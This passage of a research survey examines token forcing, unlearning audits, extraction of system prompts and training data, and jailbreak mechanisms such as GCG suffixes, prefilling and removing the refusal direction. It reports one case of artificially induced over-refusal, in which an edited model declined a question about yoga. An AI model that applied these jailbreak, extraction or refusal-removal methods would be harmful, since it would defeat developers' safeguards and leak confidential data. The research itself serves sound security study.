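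In the original experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotations, and 11% of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1. Some may be so close to the originals that the model has stored most of the wording, but others may be false positives. The researchers also mention that a chat model can count from 1 to 1,000 on request, so that text has a huge ratio even if the model hasn't stored it. A ratio barely above 1 is therefore weak evidence of storage, while a ratio of 3 or more is better evidence if the input reveals little of the text and no simple rule generates it.

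The choice of target also affects comparisons between models. Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports the same trend for *The Great Gatsby*, with one measure of extraction rising from 1.21% on Llama 2 7B to 20.91% on Llama 2 70B. Unlike a forcing test with random targets, one with well-known texts would partly measure how much each model had stored, which would make larger models look easier to control.

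### Auditing a model that is supposed to have forgotten

Developers sometimes have to remove information from a trained model, perhaps because it is private or copyrighted. Retraining without the data is expensive, so they usually adjust the existing weights instead, which is called approximate unlearning. An auditor then has to check whether the information is gone, and an obvious way is to try to force the model to output it.

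Forcing text with real tokens seems to reveal stored text that the model doesn't produce when asked normally. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and then made it unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share still compressed. They also gave a Llama 2 chat model a system prompt that told it not to give famous quotations. The model refused, yet all five quotations they tested had compression ratios above 1. This was expected, since a system prompt doesn't change the weights.

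The audit is unreliable when it uses soft tokens. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested it on chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using the same set of invented authors. For each, they compared the original model, a copy trained on the invented authors, and copies that had then unlearned some of those authors by one of seven methods. They appended soft tokens to each question and trained these until the model gave the target answer, doubling the number of soft tokens whenever the search failed.

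Forcing the answers took a similar number of soft tokens in every model. On Llama 2, the average was 3.07 for the original model, 2.95 for the copy that had learned the answers, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for the copies that had unlearned them. The original could not have known the answers, because Llama 2 came out before the invented biographies were written. An auditor who tested only an unlearned copy would have recovered every answer and concluded that the unlearning had failed, even though the same test would have produced the answers from a model that never learned them.

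Random strings show the problem even more clearly. Using soft tokens without a question, Chen and colleagues forced 150 random characters with one token and more than 400 with ten. They report that 150 characters is longer than any text in the set about invented authors. They restarted stuck searches up to ten times per string and stopped at ten soft tokens because of the compute required, so these numbers aren't upper limits.

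The information in these outputs comes from the attack. At each step of the search, the optimizer changes the soft tokens to bring the model's predictions closer to the target, which puts some information about the target into the soft tokens. They have enough capacity for this, since one vector can hold hundreds of tokens of random words on a model of this size. Chen and colleagues compare the method to prompt tuning, a form of training that leaves the weights unchanged and trains only vectors added to the input. An attack on one answer is prompt tuning with a single training example, so it isn't surprising that the model produces that answer.

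None of this proves that the seven unlearning methods worked. Chen and colleagues point out that simple rewording defeats many such methods. The number of soft tokens is also a crude score, with a standard deviation of about 3 for averages of about 3. It could hide small differences between the models that a finer measure, such as the number of optimization steps, might reveal.

A better audit withholds the answer from the search. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes the general principle that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible. Schwarzschild and colleagues took a similar approach with a version of Llama 2 that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. When asked in Russian, it still answered questions about the books correctly. A question in Russian cannot contain the answer in the way a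 trained vector can, so those answers must have come from the weights. They also ran searches that aimed only for an agreeable reply and included nothing about the true answer. These searches recovered 57% of the correct answers from the original model and 50% after unlearning.

### Extracting a hidden system prompt

A searcher can also avoid supplying the text by looking for one control input that works on many secrets. Geiping and colleagues did this with system prompts, which developers often want to keep confidential because competitors could use them to copy a product. They collected a set of system prompts, added an instruction never to reveal them, and used GCG to find a suffix that made Llama 2 7B repeat whichever system prompt was in its context. They then tested the same suffix on system prompts that the search had never used.

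The best suffix had a success rate of 90.40%. It was fixed before the test, so it could not contain the unseen prompts, and the model must have copied them from its context. A more dangerous version, which also made the model send the prompt to the attacker through an imaginary email tool, had a success rate of 54.70%. Other suffixes, tested on a second collection of prompts, reached 61.84% on Llama 2 13B and 40.23% on Vicuna 13B.

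As in the numbers test, these percentages measure average overlap with the target, not how often the model revealed a whole prompt. System prompts from one collection may share stock phrases, which would raise the overlap even if the model copied nothing. Comparing each output with a different system prompt would show how much overlap comes from shared phrases. Hiding a long random string in the system prompt would be a better test, because the model could produce the string only by copying it from the prompt.

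This attack uses the same search as token forcing and, like the repetition shortcut in *Claudini*, exploits the model's ability to copy text. Many of the suffixes contain words that refer to positions or to repetition. In this attack, however, the copied text comes from the developer, who told the model to keep it secret, so repeating it is a leak. The leak isn't evidence about the training data, because a model that had memorized no documents could still copy the text.

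### Recovering training data that the attacker does not know

An attacker trying to extract training data usually doesn't know the text in advance and so has no target to give an optimizer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) worked under this restriction in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They gave models without safety training random five-token snippets from Wikipedia as prompts, then searched the training data for the output. They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical. They chose this length by comparing new news articles with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. For most of the open models, between 0.1% and 1% of the generated tokens belonged to these matches.

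ChatGPT seemed much safer at first because it answers like an assistant instead of continuing the text it is given. Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. After many repetitions, it sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, part of which matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text word for word. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal information, and some contained random identifiers, such as a bitcoin address, that no model could have guessed. One repeated word doesn't contain enough information to specify a page of text or a random address, so the model must have stored them.

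Unlike token forcing, where the attacker chooses the exact output but learns nothing from it, this attack gave Nasr and colleagues new information but no control over which passage came out. They also found that stored text can be hard to bring out on purpose, so a model can fail an ordinary test on text it has certainly stored. They took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already revealed, entered the beginning of each, and asked for the next 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, but a closely related model without the conversational format completed 75%.

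Later work recovered much longer texts from newer models. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for the rest, and kept asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to vary the spelling and word order of the instruction at random until one version worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly word for word. In the best runs, these passages covered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. These figures aren't a ranking because the settings differed between models. Most experiments with other books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

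The first step for Claude and GPT-4.1 is a little like token forcing, because the experimenters compared each reply with the true continuation and kept a version that came close. But this step supplies far less information. The experimenters allowed at most 10,000 versions, and choosing one of 10,000 conveys at most about 13 bits, less than one random token carries, so the rest of the book had to come from the model. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

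Another method is to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) so that it goes back to continuing text. Cooper (2026) recounts in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that Rando, Tramèr and colleagues recovered passages of New York Times articles from ChatGPT this way. The fine-tuning data must not include the text in question, or the experimenter would be adding that text to the model.

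A prompt can also reveal the text it is meant to extract, as the dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows. The paper fine-tuned commercial models on some books and gave them plot summaries of passages from others. The fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced long stretches of the originals, while the ordinary version wrote new text with the same plot. The paper reported that the outputs contained up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this counts every matching run of five words across 100 attempts per passage, when the usual minimum for claiming memorization is about 37 words. The summaries were also half as long as the passages and followed the same sentence order, so they revealed much of the content. The study removed phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but it did not test a book that the models could not have seen. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which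 run to hundreds of words, as real extraction. The study therefore shows that the models had stored parts of some books, but the 85–90% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Telling a leak from a copy

The missing test in that dispute is what Cooper and colleagues call a matched comparison. They run the same procedure on suspected training texts and on similar texts that the model cannot have seen, and claim memorization only for texts that score higher than the unseen ones. If $s$ is the suspected text and $W_1, \dots, W_N$ are the unseen texts, they compute

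$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \mathrm{score}(W_i) \ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}|}{N+1}$$

With 99 unseen texts, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01 if none scores as high as $s$, and 0.31 if 30 of them do. Claiming memorization only when $\hat{p}$ is at most 0.01 produces false positives for at most 1% of unseen texts, provided the unseen texts are comparable with the suspected ones.

This rule removes copying as a source of error. When Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat passages word for word, it succeeded on 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of unseen ones, so its successes were not evidence that it had memorized the passages. The audit by Chen and colleagues fails in the same way, because the model that had learned the answers and the original Llama 2 needed equally many soft tokens to produce them.

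Longer matches are also stronger evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from passages written too late to be in the training data, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be due to the text being predictable. For 50-token continuations, the match rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. Ten tokens, a common target length in forcing experiments, is too short for a single match to prove that a model stored the text.

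A low loss on a text is not evidence that the model memorized it if an optimizer wrote the prompt. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code* and on a newer novel by the same author that the model had not seen. They prompted the model with the 50 tokens before each passage. No 50-token passage of the author's own prose in the newer novel had a probability above $10^{-21}$, so they treated the 68.5% of the older book that exceeded this threshold as memorized. The threshold equals a mean loss of about 0.97 per token, and a loss below it is good evidence of memorization here because the prompts were natural text. The best searches in *Claudini* reached a loss of 0.26 on random tokens that no model had stored, because they tuned the prompt to the target.

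Stored text can also be hard to extract. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. With 100,000 attempts, Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, although the model had memorized 68.5% of it.

A forced output is good evidence of a leak if the model produces a long text that the attacker did not supply, and the same method fails on comparable text that the model could not have known or read. The training passages from ChatGPT and the books from commercial models meet this standard reasonably well. So do system prompts that the attacker had not seen, though these leak from the context. An exact string that the attacker chose in advance does not meet the standard, even if it is a real person's address, unless the input is far too short to explain the result or similar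 strings that the model has not seen are much harder to force.

Scores on random targets don't directly measure leaks, because a random target contains nothing to leak. They could still predict leaks indirectly, most plausibly leaks of system prompts, because forcing a random target and extracting a system prompt use the same kind of search and both benefit from a model's ability to copy. None of these studies measured both attacks on the same set of models, which would be necessary to test this.

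## Forcing, safety training and refusal

Safety training might make a model harder to force into any output, and a test with random targets would then detect its effect. Or it might affect only how the model responds to harmful requests, and a random-target score would then not measure the protection that matters most against jailbreaks.

### One bit against 150

Suppose a user asks for something harmful that the model is able to provide. A jailbreak only has to change whether the model answers or refuses, and a choice between two outcomes carries at most one bit of information. A random target carries far more, because the control input has to settle every token. With $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the target carries

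$$T \log_2 V$$

bits. For $T = 10$ and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, that is 10 × 14.97, or about 150 bits. A model could therefore be easy to jailbreak but hard to force into random text, or the reverse.

One bit is too low if the model is almost certain to refuse. Suppose safety training makes it refuse a certain request 99.9% of the time. Getting an answer then means making a 1-in-1,000 event nearly certain, which takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Before the training, the model would have answered almost unaided. The same training makes a random string less likely after that request, because all replies other than refusals now share the remaining 0.1%. If their probabilities all shrink in proportion, forcing the random string takes 160 bits instead of 150. This 7% increase would be easy to miss in a noisy experiment, and there may be no increase without a harmful request in the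 prompt.

The argument assumes that the model can already produce the harmful answer, and will do so without more help once it stops refusing. It also assumes that refusal works like a single switch rather than a series of checks throughout the answer, and that safety training doesn't otherwise change how the model responds to strange inputs.

The most doubtful assumption is that the bit count measures how hard it is to find an input that works. A login page makes a yes-or-no decision, as a model does when it complies or refuses, but a long password is hard to guess because the page accepts so few inputs. A model could likewise refuse all but a very few inputs. The bit count is only a minimum for how much information the control input must convey, and working inputs may be much rarer than that minimum suggests.

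### A direction that governs refusal

Refusal does seem to work somewhat like a switch. As a model reads text, each layer represents each token as a long vector, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group at the template tokens that follow the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

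$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at many layers and positions and kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate instructions. To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation $\mathbf{x}$ the part that lies along it. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one, this gives

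$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

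Editing the direction out of the weights barely affected other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three general tests changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, though truthfulness scores fell a little more. This supports the assumption that safety training leaves the model able to give harmful answers and adds a separable decision about whether to give them. Llama 2 is a partial exception, because the edited 7B model complied with 80% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 23% with its default one.

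Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak suffix affects this direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions, first unchanged, then with a working suffix, then with random tokens of the same length. The activation at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the unchanged instructions, and adding random tokens made little difference. With the working suffix, the activation resembled those for harmless instructions. The suffix seemed to act through the attention heads, the separate units that make up a self-attention layer. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but adding the suffix shifted their attention to the suffix.

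That analysis covered one suffix on one model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 suffixes for each of four models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests and tried the resulting suffixes on the other requests. A suffix was more likely to work on a new request if it pushed the activation further away from the refusal direction. Movement at right angles to that direction mattered less, and its importance varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one only weakly predicted whether a suffix would work.

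The transfer of suffixes to other requests is evidence for the information argument, because a suffix that gets a model to answer many different questions cannot contain all of the answers. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. By contrast, an input tuned to produce one random string does not help produce another.

### How far the single direction holds

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, and a few pairs were close to 0. But adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and harmless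 prompts alike. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, models still declined 30% to 50% of prompts that were incomplete or asked for something beyond their abilities. Models therefore have more than one mechanism for declining, though it is still a fair approximation to say that a single direction controls whether they refuse harmful requests.

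*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two other challenges to the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

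This separation might reconcile the suffix result on Qwen with a finding that seems to contradict it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites another study led by Andy Zou, in which models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Both results could be true if the suffix mainly affects refusal and leaves the model's representation of harm intact.

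Kumar and Ahuja argue that different jailbreaks work in different ways. For jailbreaks that had succeeded, they replaced small parts of the model's activations with the matching parts from the plain request, which the model had refused. On Llama-3.1-8B, about six replacements, on average, restored the first token of the refusal. In one case study, one replacement strengthened a feature linked to harmful requests, and another weakened a feature linked to harmless requests for code. Refusal may therefore depend on several signals rather than one, but a few small changes can still reverse it.

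Evidence from training also suggests that refusal depends on a small part of the network. *SafeEvo* (2026) identified a refusal circuit in each of three models and trained only the parameters in it. This protected the models better than training the same number of randomly chosen parameters. On Llama-3-8B, for instance, the attack success rate was 5.5% after training the circuit and 20.3% after training the random parameters.

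### Safety training acts mostly on the first tokens

The switch also seems to operate mainly at the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained chat versions. It gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

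Qi and colleagues also tested how a reply's opening affects models without safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows an apology like this. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings likely. The chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

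As for any text, the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product, here split after the first token:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the product tiny by reducing the first factor alone. The model then looks safe in an ordinary test, but it is unlikely to refuse once someone gets past the first token. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons training stops there. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so training can rarely penalize what comes after one.

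If the pattern for harmful answers also applies to random text, which these experiments did not test, safety training would affect at most the first token or two of a ten-token random target. The remaining tokens would be about as hard to force as they were before safety training.

### The first token as a stand-in for refusal

Because the opening matters so much, researchers often save computation by checking only the first token to decide whether a model has refused. Kumar and Ahuja tested this shortcut on pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. The first token can't distinguish the refusal from the answer when both begin with the same word, which happened in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) on Llama-3.1-8B and 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) on Gemma-2-2B.

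The failures came mostly from a few types of jailbreak. One type led the model to open with a standard refusal and then add a second, unrestricted reply. Another asked for a numbered set of writing tasks, so the answer began with the Roman numeral "I", which is the same token as the "I" in "I cannot".

The shortcut is therefore acceptable for most jailbreaks if the tester knows which types to exclude. But the check covered only successful attacks, so it doesn't measure how often a model starts with an agreeable word and then refuses, which is the more important error for token forcing.

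### Recovery after a forced opening

In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that Llama 2 and Phi-3 can go back to refusing after being forced to begin with an agreeable opening, so an attack may fail even when its loss is close to zero.

Experiments by Qi and colleagues give an idea of how often this happens. They used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, as any open model and some commercial interfaces allow. Prefilling is equivalent to successful token forcing, since the opening is certain to appear. The table shows how often the chat version of Llama 2 7B went on to give a harmful answer, before and after extra training in recovery. The last two rows show attacks with GCG suffixes on two sets of requests.

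| Attack | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Even the original model gave no harmful answer in more than half of the cases after five prefilled tokens. The judge, GPT-4, assessed only harm, so some of these replies may have been incoherent or harmless answers rather than refusals. After 40 tokens, the rate of harmful answers was not far below the 68.6% that the version without safety training reached with no attack, so little of the training's effect seems to remain by that point.

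For the recovery training, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in half of the training steps, and immediately in the other half. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own answers to harmless instructions. In a standard comparison of answer quality, its win rate against a reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

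These results weaken the link between forcing and harm. Two versions of the same model might be equally easy to force into an agreeable opening, yet differ more than tenfold in how often they go on to produce harmful output. Qi and colleagues did not report the token-forcing loss for both versions, so it is unclear whether the recovery training also changed how easy the model is to force.

GCG suffixes lost much less of their effect than prefilling did. Their success rate on the retrained model was about 18%, compared with 3% to 5% for prefilling. If a suffix only forced the opening, the two rates should have been close, so suffixes probably do something more. They may, for example, suppress the refusal direction. A suffix also stays in the context while the model writes, so it can keep influencing later tokens.

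The exact figure for GCG is uncertain. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tested the same kind of recovery training on the same chat model and found a GCG success rate of only 1.6%, while its own method lowered the rate to 0.4%. For the original model, it reports a rate of 51.0%, with a standard deviation of 42.9 points. With so much variation, a difference in the search could easily explain the gap between the two papers' results.

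Other training methods also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged method and compares it with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful reply. Averaged over three models, the score was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. The staged method also made models more resistant to prefilling.

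A model that continues a harmful answer may still have the information it needs to recover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the activations there. These activations made harmful and harmless replies easy to tell apart, and increasingly so as the reply got longer. The activations at ordinary words in the reply gave a much weaker signal.

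Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to change course after a forced opening, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that reasoning training raised one model's harmful score from 16.70 to 60.40. Further safety training reversed most of this increase but reduced the model's reasoning accuracy. These results show that reasoning training can weaken refusal in general, but the experiments did not force any openings, so they don't show how well such a model recovers from one. It's also unclear what would count as an opening, because an attacker could force the start of either the reasoning or the final answer.

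### Harmless and forbidden targets

The examples from Geiping and colleagues don't suggest that safety training makes harmful text itself harder to force than harmless text, but there are very few of them. The 15-digit number in their numbers test took 256 control tokens to force, whereas a two-word profanity took 8 or 16. Across nine profanity examples on several chat models, the success rate was at least 90% for seven, and 43% and 33% for the other two.

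The forbidden target was far shorter, and several of the control inputs contained a misspelled form of it, so the difference in length isn't evidence about safety training. Geiping and colleagues also chose the examples to illustrate how attacks work, not to estimate rates. They also searched for strings that make Llama 2 refuse regardless of the text before them, and found that short strings mentioning bombs or guns were enough. Refusal therefore seems easy to trigger as well as to suppress, as one would expect from the information argument.

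*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports a larger test, which used GCG to find 20 control tokens that would make a chat model produce an exact sentence. These tokens were the user's entire prompt, so there was no harmful request to refuse. The test used 200 targets from each of four sources, including AdvBench, a collection of toxic and otherwise harmful strings. The table shows how often the model's output contained the exact target.

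| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails | Toxic strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

All four models produced the toxic strings more often than any of the harmless texts. The sources also differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that safety training made toxic strings easier to force. Short targets are much easier: for targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B, but for targets of more than 22 tokens it was below 20% and 10%, respectively. Sources with text that was more predictable to the models were also easier. Still, the results show no sign that safety training protects against harmful strings as such, which would be surprising if that protection were strong.

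Llama 2 was harder to force than Vicuna on every source, and for the 7B versions the gap was 26 percentage points on both Wikipedia sentences and toxic strings. Whatever makes Llama 2 harder to force therefore seems to apply to text in general. Its strict safety training may be the cause. Cherepanova and Zou suggest another explanation, that Vicuna's extensive training in helpfulness makes it respond more readily to strange inputs. The models differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right.

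Such tests may never trigger refusal, because refusal normally depends on the model recognizing a harmful request, and a string of gibberish contains no clear request. Refusal also depends on the form of the expected answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, rewrote multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as open questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open versions, but it almost never refused when it had to choose a letter, even on questions it usually refused in open form.

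The activations showed a similar difference. For questions that the model usually refused, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and only 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The instruction to answer with a letter prevented refusal wherever it appeared in the prompt. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten attention heads that help select the letter, the probability of a typical refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. This recovery was small, and the effects were weaker on Qwen3-8B, but the experiment shows that the kind of output a prompt calls for can keep a model from refusing, even without a suffix found by search. A random ten-token target is even less like a normal reply, which is another reason to doubt that forcing a model to produce one tests refusal.

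### Comparing versions of the same model

Forcing the same target outputs from one model at each stage of its development would most cleanly isolate the effect of safety training. Existing comparisons do only part of this.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) measured the loss on a typical attack target, an opening starting with "Sure, here's", after a harmless request for a blog post about a programming library. Several model versions that researchers had hardened against attacks, some through adversarial training, had extremely high losses. Because the request was harmless, the high loss probably arose because hardening had made that particular phrase unlikely, since it resembles openings in the data used for hardening. A tester who used this target to compare how easily models can be forced would find the hardened models very difficult to force, even if another agreeable opening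 was as easy to force as before. Random targets avoid this bias because no training set contains them.

That comparison measured the loss without running a search, so it shows where a search would start but not how far it would get. The best evidence on how adversarial training affects a full search comes from Howe and colleagues, who found that classifiers became harder to flip after training on attack strings. However, their targets were single labels rather than strings of text.

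Comparing a base model with its finished chat version would mix the effects of safety training with those of instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because the two usually happen together. Instruction tuning makes conversational openings much more likely, which should make a random first token harder to force. But it also makes the model better at following instructions, including a request to repeat a string, so its net effect on random targets could go either way.

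Chen and colleagues used soft tokens to force long random strings from chat models, so safety training does not prevent forcing with soft tokens. They did not run the same test on versions without safety training, so the training might still have changed how hard the strings were to force.

No study seems to have isolated how safety training affects the difficulty of forcing random targets made of real tokens. Such a study would start from an instruction-tuned model without safety training and make two copies, one trained on refusals and the other on the same amount of harmless data. All three versions would share a tokenizer, so the same targets would work for all of them. The tester would tune the search separately for each version and try to force both random strings and compliant openings in reply to harmful requests. If refusal training made both harder to force by similar amounts, it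 would have changed how the model responds to strange inputs generally, and the case for using random targets to measure controllability would be much stronger.

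## Forcing and jailbreak risk

Someone who forces an output wants one exact string, while a jailbreaker will accept any reply that helps with the harmful request. Let $H$ be the set of all such replies to a request $x$. With a control input $u$, the chance that a jailbreak succeeds is

$$p(\text{jailbreak} \mid x, u) = \sum_{h \in H} p(h \mid x, u)$$

A forcing test measures the probability of a single string. If a model divides its probability evenly among a million harmful answers, the jailbreak always succeeds, but each answer has a probability of only one in a million. A model can also produce a forced opening and then refuse, so forcing can succeed when the jailbreak fails. A random target isn't in $H$. Ease of forcing therefore tracks jailbreak risk only if the total probability of the answers in $H$ is easy to raise in models that are easy to force (premise 2), and if real attackers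 face similar difficulties in raising it (premise 3).

### Exact strings and harmful requests

Zou and colleagues measured both forcing and jailbreaking on the same two models in 2023. Their AdvBench collection has 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, and 500 harmful requests. They took the first 100 of each and gave four optimizers 500 steps to find 20 control tokens. In the string test, those tokens were the whole user message, and the model had to output the exact string to count as a success. In the request test, the tokens followed the harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted.

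| Model | Optimizer | Exact strings | Loss on the strings | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Vicuna 7B | PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 11% |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | PEZ | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% |

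With GCG, Vicuna was easier both to force and to jailbreak. That agrees with premise 2, but two models are too few to establish a correlation. Any two measures that differ between two models correlate perfectly, positively or negatively, and unrelated measures would rank the models in the same order half the time.

Replacing AutoPrompt with GCG raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 3% to 57% for exact strings, but only from 45% to 56% for harmful requests. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt forced only a quarter of the strings but jailbroke the model on 95% of harmful requests. Difficulty in forcing exact strings therefore did not protect either model from being jailbroken with the same optimizer.

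Zou and colleagues also optimized a single suffix on 25 requests at once. When they tried it on 100 new requests, Llama 2 complied with 84% of them. Suffixes tailored to a single request had worked 56% of the time. The shared suffix was better at jailbreaking, even though it presumably can't make each of its 25 targets as probable as a tailored suffix could.

### Where loss and success part

Most jailbreak searches reduce the loss on an agreeable opening, on the assumption that harmful help will follow. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tested how suffix length affects the success of such attacks. Its search raised the probability that Gemma-7B would begin its reply with "Sure". With 1,000 search steps, suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest attack success rate of the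 lengths tested, even though some other lengths gave "Sure" a lower probability.

They give two reasons why long suffixes do badly. More tokens should allow a better result in principle, but in practice it is hard for the search to use them well. A very long suffix also tends to distract the model, which says "Sure" and then answers an unrelated request. This counts as a success under the token-forcing loss, but the attacker gets nothing useful. The test covered one model and a short search, so the best length may differ elsewhere.

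A jailbreak can also succeed when the loss on the target opening is still high. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, examined suffixes that GCG had found on Llama 3 8B. When this model answers harmless questions, its loss on the first ten tokens of its own answers is between 0.04 and 0.24. After a successful attack, its loss on the opening that GCG had tried to force was still well above that range. The model gave harmful answers but tended to begin them with different words.

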